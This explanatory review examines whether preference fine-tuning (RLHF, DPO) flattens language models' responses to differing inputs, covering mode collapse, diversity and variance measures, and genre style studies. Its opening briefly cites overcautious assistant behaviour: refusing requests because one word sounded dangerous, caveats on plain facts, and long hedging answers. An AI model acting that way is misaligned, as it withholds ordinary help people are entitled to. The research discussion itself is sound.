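# Does preference fine-tuning make language models less sensitive to the individual input?

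## What does it mean for training to flatten a model's response to its input?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, called the prompt or input, and assigns a probability to every word fragment that could come next. It writes an answer by drawing one fragment after another from those probabilities. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce different answers. Developers first train the network to predict trillions of fragments of ordinary text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may write an answer or more questions, since both patterns occur on the web.

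Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to turn the base model into an assistant. A recurring worry is that this phase makes the assistant respond too similarly to inputs that call for different treatment. For example, it may write three paragraphs where a line would do, add a caveat to a plain fact, or refuse a request because one word sounded dangerous. The worry is mainly about preference fine-tuning, the part of post-training that uses judgements of which of several answers is better. People describe several other complaints in the same words, and most of the evidence they cite for this worry is about one of those complaints instead.

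### From base model to assistant

OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote example answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained the model to reproduce them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score, higher for answers the contractors would probably prefer. In the last step, the model answered further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring kind more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The contractors much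 preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, though Ouyang and colleagues list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes.

The last step includes a penalty that grows as the assistant's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the SFT model it started from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without the penalty the assistant could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Concern about sameness among answers to one prompt therefore shaped the method from early on.

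Rafailov and colleagues also introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO takes a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. Pairs that the model currently ranks incorrectly get more weight. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses no preferences, because its reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests.

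In practice, the training stages overlap more than their labels suggest, which makes it harder to attribute a behavior to one stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a pipeline whose data and intermediate models are all public. The developers deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning late in the base model's pretraining. For the reasoning version, other companies' finished assistants wrote most of the SFT answers, some 2.3 million of them, so the model could pick up habits at the SFT stage that those assistants had acquired from their own tuning. For that version's 200,000 preference pairs, the developers took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. They assumed the large model's answer was better and used no judge to compare the two.

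### Two sources of variation

Take any behaviour that one can put a number on, such as the length of an answer in words. Call it b, and call the prompt x. Over a large set of prompts and answers b varies for two reasons, and a standard identity, the law of total variance, separates them:

Var(b) = E[Var(b|x)] + Var(E[b|x])

The first term measures how much answer length varies when the model is asked the same question many times. It is the variance of the lengths for each question, averaged over all the questions. The second term is the variance of the average length from question to question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applies the identity to benchmark scores, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the first term prediction variance and the second data variance.

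The worry about uniform behaviour concerns the second term, but much of the research on post-training and variety concerns the first. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) sorts such studies by what they measured, and some looked only at repeated answers to one input. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Their per-input diversity is the variety within each set of 16, averaged over the prompts. Their across-input diversity is the variety in a pool made up of one answer from each set.

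That second measure is close to Var(E[b|x]), the quantity wanted here, but not the same. A pool with one random answer per prompt varies both because the prompts differ and because each answer is a random draw, so its variance corresponds to the total on the left of the equation. It can fall when per-input diversity falls, even if the model responds to its prompts exactly as before. Professional prompt writers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) had the same difficulty. They wanted to know whether a difference between the outputs of two prompts was meaningful or noise, and a single answer from each can't show which.

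### Why a slope is the better measure

Even a clean estimate of the between-prompt term can mislead, because it depends on which prompts the tester chose. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran ten prompts a hundred times each on twelve models. All ten prompts asked for things to do with a plastic bottle. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas the models gave. None of the prompts was designed to change the number of ideas, so the 4% doesn't show that models ignore requests about quantity.

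Variance also doesn't measure whether responses change in the right direction. A model that wrote 600 words where 20 were needed and 20 where 600 were needed would vary as much in length between prompts as a model that always wrote the right amount.

Both problems go away if the tester first writes down what each input needs, n(x), and then asks how closely behaviour follows it. Fit a straight line to the averages:

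E[b|x] = α + β·n(x) + remainder

Training flattens a model's response when it moves the slope β towards zero. The slope measures input sensitivity. When β is 1, an input that needs a hundred more words gets a hundred more, and when β is 0, need makes no difference. A change of the same size and direction on every input affects only the intercept α. The remainder is the variation between prompts that is unrelated to need. If the line is a least-squares fit, the between-prompt variance is exactly β²·Var(n) plus the variance of the remainder.

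Suppose there are just two questions, one deserving 20 words and the other 600, and four models answer them.

| Model | Average words, short question | Average words, long question | Do repeated answers differ? | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 600 | yes | 1 |
| B | 300 | 340 | yes | 0.07 |
| C | 20 | 600 | no, one fixed text per question | 1 |
| D | 320 | 900 | yes | 1 |

Model A gives each question an answer of the right length. Model B gives the second question only 40 extra words when it needs 580, so its slope is 40/580, or about 0.07. The variance in its answer length between prompts is 400, compared with 84,100 for A. Model C has no per-input diversity, which would be a problem in a story generator, but its answers fit the questions as well as A's do. Model D's answers are all 300 words too long, but it still gives the second question the full 580 extra words.

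Only B is flattened, but the usual statistics don't detect it. Average length over the two questions is 310 words for A and 320 for B, so B looks unchanged, while D's average of 610 would wrongly suggest a problem. A test of how much repeated answers differ would flag C but not B, because B could write a hundred quite different 300-word answers to the short question. Finding that tuned models write longer on average, refuse more on average or produce less varied samples is therefore not yet evidence that tuning makes them less sensitive to the individual input.

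The slope in this example depends on the scale of measurement. D has a slope of 1 when length is measured in words. But the long question should get 30 times as many words as the short one and gets less than three times as many, so on a logarithmic scale the slope is about 0.3. Neither scale is the true one, so a tester has to choose before seeing the results. The choice matters more for behaviours with a ceiling. Once a model refuses nearly everything, its refusal rate hardly varies between requests. This is called saturation, and it can happen even if training only added the same push towards refusal on every request.

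Someone also has to decide what an input needs. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, partly avoid this problem by taking the target from the request itself. They wrote 287 requests, each in standard American English and in several other varieties, and counted features such as British spellings in the requests and the replies. Their convergence ratio divides the difference between two replies by the difference between the requests that prompted them, so it is effectively a slope. For British spelling in one open model, OLMo-2-7B, the ratio was 0.17 in the base model, 0.12 after SFT, 0.06 after DPO, and still 0.06 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This decline is flattening as defined here, though the ratio was already low in the base model.

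Kou and colleagues also found that after DPO the same model hardly ever used features of African American English by default, but when asked to, it produced them at more than half the rate found in authentic text. A low slope therefore describes what a model does unprompted and is weak evidence of what it can do. A higher slope isn't always better. When the team added 60,000 preference pairs that rewarded dialect to the training of a smaller model, its replies to Singlish speakers used the features in those pairs at one to nine times the users' own rate, and some dialect appeared in replies to people who had used none. Kou and colleagues leave it to the speakers of each variety to decide whether a slope of 1 is the right target.

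### Insensitivity worth having

Some changes to a question, such as a typo or a paraphrase, should not change the answer. The method for testing language software in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) checks for this with invariance tests, which alter the input in a way that should not affect the output. For instance, a test might swap one place name for another when the task is to judge whether a review is favourable. The method also includes directional expectation tests, which alter the input in a way that should change the output and check that it changes in the right direction. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found both kinds of failure in deep networks, which were too sensitive to changes that were irrelevant to the task and too invariant to changes that were relevant.

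Language models are still sensitive to changes in wording that shouldn't affect their answers. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray characters and rewordings to standard benchmark questions without changing the correct answers. It then split the variance in correctness much as above, into differences between questions and differences between wordings of the same question. For some models, wording accounted for up to half of the variance. This is an upper limit because each wording was run only once, so some of that half may be ordinary randomness in the answers. Training that reduced the variance due to wording would make a model respond less to its input, and that would be an improvement. In terms of the fitted line, a good training method reduces the remainder and leaves β unchanged. A study that reports only that a model became "less sensitive to the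 prompt" doesn't show which of the two changed.

### What a comparison can pin on preference fine-tuning

Suppose a tester finds a low slope in a finished assistant. Whether preference fine-tuning caused it depends on what the assistant is compared with.

Comparing a post-trained model with its base model is easiest, but it supports the weakest conclusion. The two are separated by SFT, preference training, reinforcement learning and the chat format, so any difference can only be attributed to post-training as a whole. Base models also have to be prompted differently. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which put 96 prompts to models at successive stages of training, sampled the base models as raw text completion, and it cautions that part of the change from base to SFT is learning to answer at all. If a base model drifts off topic after a short question, the length of its output doesn't measure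 its sensitivity to the input. Finding no difference is also ambiguous when the base model has already been trained on instruction data, as Olmo 3's had.

Comparing an SFT model with a preference-tuned model that started from it removes most of this, because both can answer questions and they differ only in the preference stage. Kirk and colleagues made this comparison and added a control. Besides running RLHF, they drew 16 answers to each prompt from the untouched SFT model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. If this best-of-16 sampling shows the same change as RLHF, the preferences captured in the reward model are enough to explain it. If only RLHF shows the change, the reinforcement learning is the more likely cause. This design comes nearest to answering the question, though its results strictly apply to one set of preference data and one starting model.

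A third option is now available because a few developers publish a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, after each training stage. Researchers can use these to follow a behaviour from base to SFT to DPO to reinforcement learning in a realistic model. However, a change between checkpoints can't be attributed to the method alone, because the data and the starting point change too. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two lines of Olmo 3 that went through the same methods in the same order on different data. DPO removed much more variety in one line than in the other. The difference in data may explain this, or DPO may have had less variety left to remove in the second line, since SFT had already removed most of it.

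Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that a single sequence of stages can't separate what a stage does from what it inherits. They therefore trained the same base models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then a form of reinforcement learning, and SFT then both in either order. They measured how far each model exaggerated the majority opinion in its training data. The exaggeration was the smallest of the five when DPO came before reinforcement learning, but it stayed strong when those two stages were swapped.

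## Do answers to different prompts become more alike?

Much of the belief that RLHF makes a model's answers alike goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post by janus, a pseudonymous writer then at the AI safety company Conjecture. Janus asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a tuned model, for a random integer between 0 and 100. It strongly favoured 97, while an untuned model spread its probability more widely. Janus called this mode collapse, after the mode, the most probable outcome of a distribution.

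The title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* originally ended with "due to RLHF", but OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning it on highly rated samples, which is a form of SFT, not RLHF. Janus corrected the post by asking readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it mentioned RLHF, and announced the correction in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. The observations stood, but as evidence about this form of SFT rather than about RLHF.

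A reply from the same company, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compared text-davinci-002 with its base model and with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The test measured entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one next word fragment and grows as the probability spreads out. On four prompts that called for a random number, entropy did not differ consistently between the base model and the tuned ones, and the RLHF model did not settle on 97. Four prompts is a small sample, and according to a later note in the post, OpenAI's GPT-4 report contains a case where RLHF did lower entropy.

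A commenter on the reply objected that the entropy of the next fragment can miss the sameness people complain about. The commenter's example was a model that OpenAI researchers had trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories ended at a wedding party whatever opening they gave it. Such a model may have many likely options for each word and still always produce the same ending. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes variety in the next fragment from variety in whole outputs. It found that SFT and reward-based tuning affect the two differently, so measuring one can't replace measuring the other.

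The number 97 and the wedding party also illustrate different problems. Always picking 97 is a loss of per-input diversity, meaning variety among answers to the same prompt. The worry about uniform behaviour concerns cases like the wedding parties, which turned up in answers to unrelated prompts.

### Summaries of 500 Reddit posts

Kirk and colleagues looked for both problems in one experiment. They trained LLaMA 7B, a 2023 base model from Meta that is small by current standards, to summarise Reddit posts. SFT used about 120,000 posts with their summaries, and the reward model learned from about 64,000 human choices between two summaries. In the diversity test, both the SFT and RLHF models wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

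They scored variety in three ways. The first score counts distinct sequences of one to five words, with a correction for length. The second uses a network called Sentence-BERT to turn each summary into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors, so summaries that mean the same thing score near 0. The third uses a classifier to predict whether a sentence in one summary implies or contradicts a sentence in another, and more contradictions give a higher score.

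Compared with SFT, RLHF greatly reduced variety in wording and meaning among repeated summaries of the same post, but only slightly among summaries of different posts. The logical score did not differ meaningfully between the models in either test. The drop across different posts is small enough that it could come entirely from the loss of variety among answers to the same post, but Kirk and colleagues describe it as the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF makes a model's answers to different inputs more alike.

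The best-of-16 control did not show the drop in diversity across inputs. Its summaries varied from post to post at least as much as ordinary SFT summaries in wording and meaning, which suggests that the reinforcement learning is a cause. GPT-4 judged the control's summaries better than RLHF's, but the control has to generate 16 times as much text for each answer.

When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty that keeps an RLHF model close to its SFT starting point, the summaries got worse, as one would expect, but repeated summaries of the same post also became less varied. They tested this on one task and offer no explanation. The Conjecture reply had argued that the penalty should instead keep the RLHF model's entropy near that of the SFT model. It gave a mathematical bound to support this, but admitted that the bound might be too loose to matter.

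Kirk and colleagues ran the same diversity measures on models trained to follow general instructions and found no meaningful differences between them. This could mean that RLHF doesn't make answers more alike when the prompts are much more varied than Reddit posts, but they suspect the measures are the reason. Other researchers designed the measures for outputs of about a sentence, and the RLHF model's longer answers make the comparison harder to interpret.

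The instruction-following models do provide indirect evidence about input sensitivity. If tuning made a model less sensitive to its input, the model should do badly on requests unlike those it was trained on. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with reference answers on three sets of prompts: one like the training data, one from a mixture of other sources, and one of instructions with several linked steps, such as sorting five emotions into two categories and explaining each placement. The RLHF model lost much less of its performance than the SFT model on the multi-step instructions, which were the most unfamiliar prompts, but both models kept their performance equally well on the mixed set. When the summarisation models moved from Reddit posts to news articles, RLHF kept no more of its performance than SFT, though its summaries were still better. The evidence that RLHF generalises better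 therefore rests mainly on one test set, but doing well on that set requires picking up every part of a request, which a model that had stopped responding to its input could not do.

### Which stage removes the variety

Earlier studies listed by Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of variety among a model's answers to the same prompt to DPO in storytelling, the reward step in creative tasks and SFT in reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as much as the method, and tested this on 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters. Each checkpoint answered every prompt 16 times on 15 tasks, from maths and code to stories and contested moral questions.

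The table shows how much each training stage changes Sentence-BERT diversity, as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models are trained from the base model with reinforcement learning, without SFT or DPO.

| Olmo 3 line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
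| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed more variety than DPO in both lines. The Think line's SFT used answers from only two other models, and variety fell by a similar amount across all 15 tasks. The Instruct line's SFT started from the Think model after this loss, used answers from a wider set of sources, and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed 23 points. Karouzos and colleagues would have found preference fine-tuning almost harmless if they had studied only the Think line, and a major cause of lost variety if they had studied only the Instruct line.

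The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but they had also changed much less than the finished Think model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they answered between 50% and 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. Judges liked their stories no better than the base model's. Some of the diversity they kept is probably due to the training having little effect on those tasks, so the result doesn't rule out reinforcement learning as a cause of lost diversity. The kind of reward mattered too. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of base diversity on average, and one rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%.

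Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering narrowed the Think models' answers. They conclude that suppressing the reasoning restored no variety on any task, but their detailed results contain exceptions. On Reddit summaries, the final Think model's diversity score rose from 0.16 to 0.32 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35. Suppressing the reasoning also made summaries of news articles much worse, so some of the recovered variety may come from bad summaries. On maths and contested questions the scores barely changed, which supports their view that the narrowing there is in the trained weights.

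Karouzos and colleagues computed every score within a set of 16 answers to one prompt and then averaged over prompts, so all of this evidence is about repeated answers to the same prompt. Losing variety among those answers can do harm even if every answer still fits its question. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4 points. The Think model had less room to improve, but its 16 attempts were also nearly identical and gave little independent evidence. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, taking the most common answer made every model less accurate, because that answer was often the misconception.

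### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas

A base model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong, and there are more ways to be wrong than right. Karouzos and colleagues therefore also measured diversity among correct answers only, on six tasks where a program can check correctness. If the drop from base to tuned model disappears, it came only from tuning removing errors, but any drop that remains is a loss of diversity among correct answers.

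The split depended heavily on the task. On IFEval, where instructions set checkable conditions such as a format, 83% of the drop remained among the correct answers. Between 57% and 64% remained on maths problems, and 38% and less than 10% on two sets of short programming tasks. No such split is possible for stories and opinions, where a loss of variety matters most to users, because nobody can check them for correctness. Stories from the finished Think model had less than half the base model's diversity in meaning, and an AI judge preferred them to the base model's stories in more than 97% of comparisons.

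In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that only variety among acceptable answers should count. They wrote 108 programming prompts that specify the form of the input but leave the program's purpose open, and drew 32 programs per prompt from versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 at different stages of training. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something. Two valid programs counted as different if their outputs differed on at least one test input. This measure doesn't require a language model to judge variety, and it is unaffected by differences in variable names or layout.

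Preference-tuned models scored higher than SFT models on this measure, although their programs were more alike in wording and structure. Shypula and colleagues also found that the preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among valid programs. To illustrate this pattern with invented numbers, suppose 10 of an SFT model's 32 programs run, and 9 of those do different things, while a preference-tuned model writes 25 programs that run, and 15 of those do different things. The second model repeats itself far more often among its working programs but still produces six more distinct ones.

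Most of the advantage came from models whose last stage was reinforcement learning. The gap between SFT and DPO alone was not statistically significant. The reinforcement-learning group also included models that had gone through DPO first, so the gain can't be attributed to one method.

On 100 creative writing prompts, Shypula and colleagues had a language model score the quality of the stories and how much their themes overlapped. The preference-tuned models again scored higher on the combined measure, which multiplies dissimilarity by the quality of both stories and so can rise just because the stories get better. On dissimilarity alone, the preference-tuned models' stories were more alike than those of the SFT models. Preference tuning therefore helps a reader who wants one good story, but may not help one who wants twenty stories with different plots.

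### How much variety is the right amount

Comparing a tuned model with its base model shows whether variety fell, but not whether there is now too little. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people instead. They measured the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If four answers are equally likely, that chance is one in four. The model's collision probability divided by the human one is 1 when the model's answers are as varied as people's. A ratio of 2 means the model effectively has half as many choices as people, and a ratio below 1 means its answers are more varied than theirs.

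The first test used three large opinion surveys and told the model which demographic group to answer for. Three of four instruction-tuned models were too uniform, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth started close to 1. The second test compared how similar the models' programs were in structure with how similar accepted human solutions to the same coding problems were. The median ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models were less varied than the human programmers, and both Qwen models were more varied. An instruction-tuned model can therefore be too varied on one task and too uniform on another.

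Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on the human answers. With more than about 3,000 survey answers, every model's median ratio stayed within 10% of 1 on every survey. On the coding problems, the ratios moved towards 1 from both sides. Small amounts of data could push a ratio further from 1. On one survey, the ratio of the model that had started near the human level rose to 2.2 before it came back down.

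Their mathematics explains why the error can go either way. Let p be the human probabilities of the possible answers, q the model's probabilities after one training run, and b the average error, E[q] − p, over many runs on fresh samples of data. The collision probability C is the sum of the squared probabilities, and expanding the square gives:

E[C(q)] − C(p) = Var(q) + ‖b‖² + 2p·b

Var(q) is the variance of the model's probabilities from run to run, summed over the answers. Neither it nor the squared error ‖b‖² can be negative, so both push the model towards too little variety. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers people choose most, and it can outweigh the other two. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in collision probability is at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the human distribution to the model's,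 a standard measure of how badly the model predicts human answers. SFT minimises this divergence, so with enough data the gap must close. Preference fine-tuning instead trains the model to give answers that score well, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the gap will close.

### Skeletons shared by a hundred answers

A score for variety doesn't show what the similar answers have in common. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, drew 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from Llama 2 models before and after RLHF. They adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used about equally varied phrases overall, and then looked for exact repetition. In the RLHF model's answers to a prompt, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in 60 out of 100 on average. About a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 words, roughly a sentence. (Strictly these are word fragments,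 so the passages are somewhat shorter.)

Li and colleagues located the repetition by aligning the answers with a program that biologists use for genetic sequences. When asked for the main differences between Python and JavaScript, the RLHF model produced several long passages word for word, in the same order, in nearly all of its answers, with varied wording between them. The base model's answers shared no such passages. Averaged over the prompts, the RLHF answers matched most closely at the beginning and end.

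The narrowing also appeared only in text the model had written itself. While continuing its own answer, the RLHF model gave the most likely next fragment an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base model on its own text. On text written by people, the RLHF model was about as uncertain as the base model, or slightly more so. Li and colleagues think the skeletons help keep long answers coherent by making the later parts predictable to the model. Their evidence is consistent with this, but they did not test it by removing the skeletons and checking whether coherence suffered.

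The passages repeated across answers about Python and JavaScript are specific to that question, and answers to the prompt about gene editing repeated different ones. A model can repeat passages in this way and still respond fully to its prompt. Openings and endings that recur across different prompts could suggest less sensitivity to the prompt, but Li and colleagues aligned only answers to the same prompt.

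### How much of the variation comes from the prompt

Of these studies, only the one by Kirk and colleagues compared answers to different prompts. For a second family of models, Meta's OPT, they published the diversity scores as numbers, and these are enough to separate the effect of the prompt from random variation. The calculation works because cosine similarity treats every summary as a vector e of length one. The squared length of 1 can then be split into three parts, where x is the post:

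1 = ‖E[e]‖² + Var(E[e|x]) + E[Var(e|x)]

The first part is what all summaries have in common. The second is the variation between the average summaries of different posts, and the third is the random variation among repeated summaries of the same post. Kirk and colleagues' per-input score estimates the third part, and their across-input score estimates the second and third together. Subtracting the per-input score from the across-input score would estimate the second part, which is due to the post, but they did not do this.

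| OPT model | Common to all: SFT → RLHF | Due to the post: SFT → RLHF | Random: SFT → RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 0.27 → 0.37 | 0.23 → 0.48 | 0.50 → 0.15 |
| 350 million | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.27 → 0.59 | 0.46 → 0.12 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.25 → 0.53 | 0.48 → 0.15 |
| 2.7 billion | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.29 → 0.57 | 0.45 → 0.13 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.27 → 0.27 | 0.28 → 0.67 | 0.45 → 0.06 |

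At every model size, RLHF roughly doubled or more than doubled the share of variation between summaries that was due to the post. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, that share rose from 38% after SFT to 92% after RLHF. Kirk and colleagues concluded from the across-input scores that RLHF models tend towards certain topics regardless of the input. The first column partly supports this, because the summaries came to have more in common in four of the five models. But that increase was small compared with the fall in random variation, and there was no increase at the largest size. The LLaMA results must show the same pattern for meaning, since there too the per-input score fell much more than the across-input score.

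Kirk and colleagues sampled at full randomness, which makes an SFT model's summaries erratic. Reducing the randomness would also have increased the share of variance due to the post, so the increase doesn't show that RLHF taught the models to read more closely. The variance between posts also doesn't show whether each summary changed in the right way, although a separately trained reward model did rate the RLHF summaries above the SFT ones. For this task, the results do rule out that the summaries became alike because the models stopped responding to the posts' content.

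Summarising is an easy case because the post supplies the content, and ignoring it would be an obvious failure. The model's habits can shape much more of the answer to an open question, such as a request for advice. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of several hundred prompts at every stage of Olmo 3, so the same calculation could be done for such questions on a recent model. But it would still mostly measure subject matter. Summaries of two different posts can share a tone, a length and an opening phrase even if their content has nothing in common, and a vector meant to represent meaning may barely reflect these similarities.

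## Do models still write differently for different genres?

A news report, a chat and a poem about the same storm should differ in grammar even though they share a subject, so comparing genres tests for differences in style that a comparison of meaning can miss. It also helps to distinguish a shift in a model's average style, where everything it writes sounds more formal, from a loss of input sensitivity, where its fiction and its news reports sound more alike.

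### Scoring a text by its grammar

In linguistics, a register is the kind of language that suits a situation. In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber introduced multidimensional analysis, a way to measure register. A program counts 67 features of a text, such as past-tense verbs and pronouns. Some counts rise and fall together. For example, stories have many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while legal contracts have few of either (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, 2025). A statistical method called factor analysis groups the counts that vary together, reducing the 67 counts to six scales. The first runs from involved, interactive language to dense informational prose, and the second measures how much a text reads like a story. The other four measure how much the text depends on knowing the time and place, how openly it persuades,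 how abstract it is and how improvised it sounds.

The straight line used earlier to define input sensitivity also applies to these scores, with n(x) as the score of the human text and b as the score of the model's text in the same genre. The slope falls if the model's scores for different genres move closer together. Even a model that imitated people perfectly would not reach a slope of 1, because people's own scores vary from page to page. A fair comparison is therefore with the slope between two parts of the same human text.

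### A noun-heavy average

For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) collected 12,000 human texts from six genres: academic writing, news, fiction, speech, blogs, and film and television scripts. They gave six models about the first 500 words of each text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes.

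GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", at 5.3 times the human rate, and nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times. The tuned Llama models also used both more often than humans, while the base versions stayed much closer to human rates. A simple classifier distinguished human text from a tuned model's text with over 90% accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 75% for the base models, where guessing would give 50%. The larger models were no closer to human style than the smaller ones. These results are good evidence that post-training shifts average style, but they can't show whether SFT or preference fine-tuning is responsible.

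Reinhart and colleagues also conclude that models don't vary their language with context as people do. This claim is about how much writing differs between genres, but their main figures combine all the genres. The invented numbers below, in nominalisations per thousand words, show why we can't test the claim with a combined rate.

| Writer | Academic prose | Fiction | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
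| People | 40 | 10 | 25 | 30 |
| Model that doubles every rate | 80 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Model that adds 25 to every rate | 65 | 35 | 50 | 30 |
| Model that ignores genre | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

All three models use nominalisations at twice the human rate on average, but only the third model's rate has stopped varying by genre. The first model's rates for academic prose and fiction have moved further apart.

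The vocabulary results are more relevant to this question. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of GPT-4o's outputs and "amidst" in 27%. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are unremarkable in fiction but stand out elsewhere, and that the models used them across many genres. When a model also uses a fiction word in news and academic prose, all three genres become more alike in that respect, though how much depends on how often the word appears in each.

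Models can shift average style even when they are editing a finished text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models removed between 31% and 56% of the pronouns in human essays, even in minimal edits. The essays are all argumentative, so this result also concerns average style within one genre.

### Seventeen models, one genre

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that tuning changes style, because its abstract states that stylistic distortions do not worsen under RLHF. The study covers 17 models, four of which Mahapatra trained to test a remedy. The other 13 each wrote 1,000 answers, and a program counted 24 features in them, including headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". Mahapatra divided each feature's rate by its rate in a large sample of human-written text and averaged the ratios, so text that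 used every feature at the human rate would average 1.

Four of the base models have a tuned counterpart. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if tuning had no effect.

| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

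Distortion rose in three of the four pairs of base and tuned models, thirteenfold in one of them. None of the changes is statistically significant, but a test that can't detect a thirteenfold increase is too weak to show that tuning has no effect. The distortion score is an average, and a single feature can dominate it. The tuned OLMo model used headings at about 2,100 times the human rate, which accounts for more than four-fifths of its score. In the one pair where the score fell, more than half of the base model's score came from "delve into", a phrase so rare in the human sample that a few uses produce a very large ratio.

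There is even less evidence for the claim about RLHF. Mahapatra identifies only the two Llama models as RLHF-tuned, and one model's score rose while the other's fell. Both were compared with their base models, so the changes include the effects of every stage of post-training, not just RLHF.

Mahapatra attributes the large ratios to what he calls context shift. Users mostly ask for explanations, and explanatory documents have more headings and lists than the average web page. Some of the excess would therefore appear even if a model wrote explanations exactly as people do. This is plausible, and it is a reason not to treat the ratios as a measure of lost variety. All 15 prompts asked for expository essays on subjects such as remote work and renewable energy, so the study has no second genre for comparison.

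### When genres move apart, and when they merge

Milička and colleagues come closest to measuring that distance. They took texts from a corpus of contemporary British English, gave the first 500 words of each to various models, and scored the continuations on Biber's six scales. The base version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, imitated the human texts best. On average, its continuations differed from the human texts about as much as two parts of the same human text normally differ.

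However, the benchmark's main score is based on average shifts, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. A model whose texts all had the average human score on all six scales would have an average shift of zero and rank first, even though its scores did not vary by genre. Milička and colleagues also plotted each text separately, labelled by genre, and these plots show three patterns.

Replacing a short instruction to GPT-3.5 with the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT changed the style of its writing a lot, and by similar amounts for all kinds of text. The model was the same, so training didn't cause this change. Texts from the old base model davinci-002 also differed in style from the human ones without strong genre effects, so a nearly uniform shift isn't unique to tuned models.

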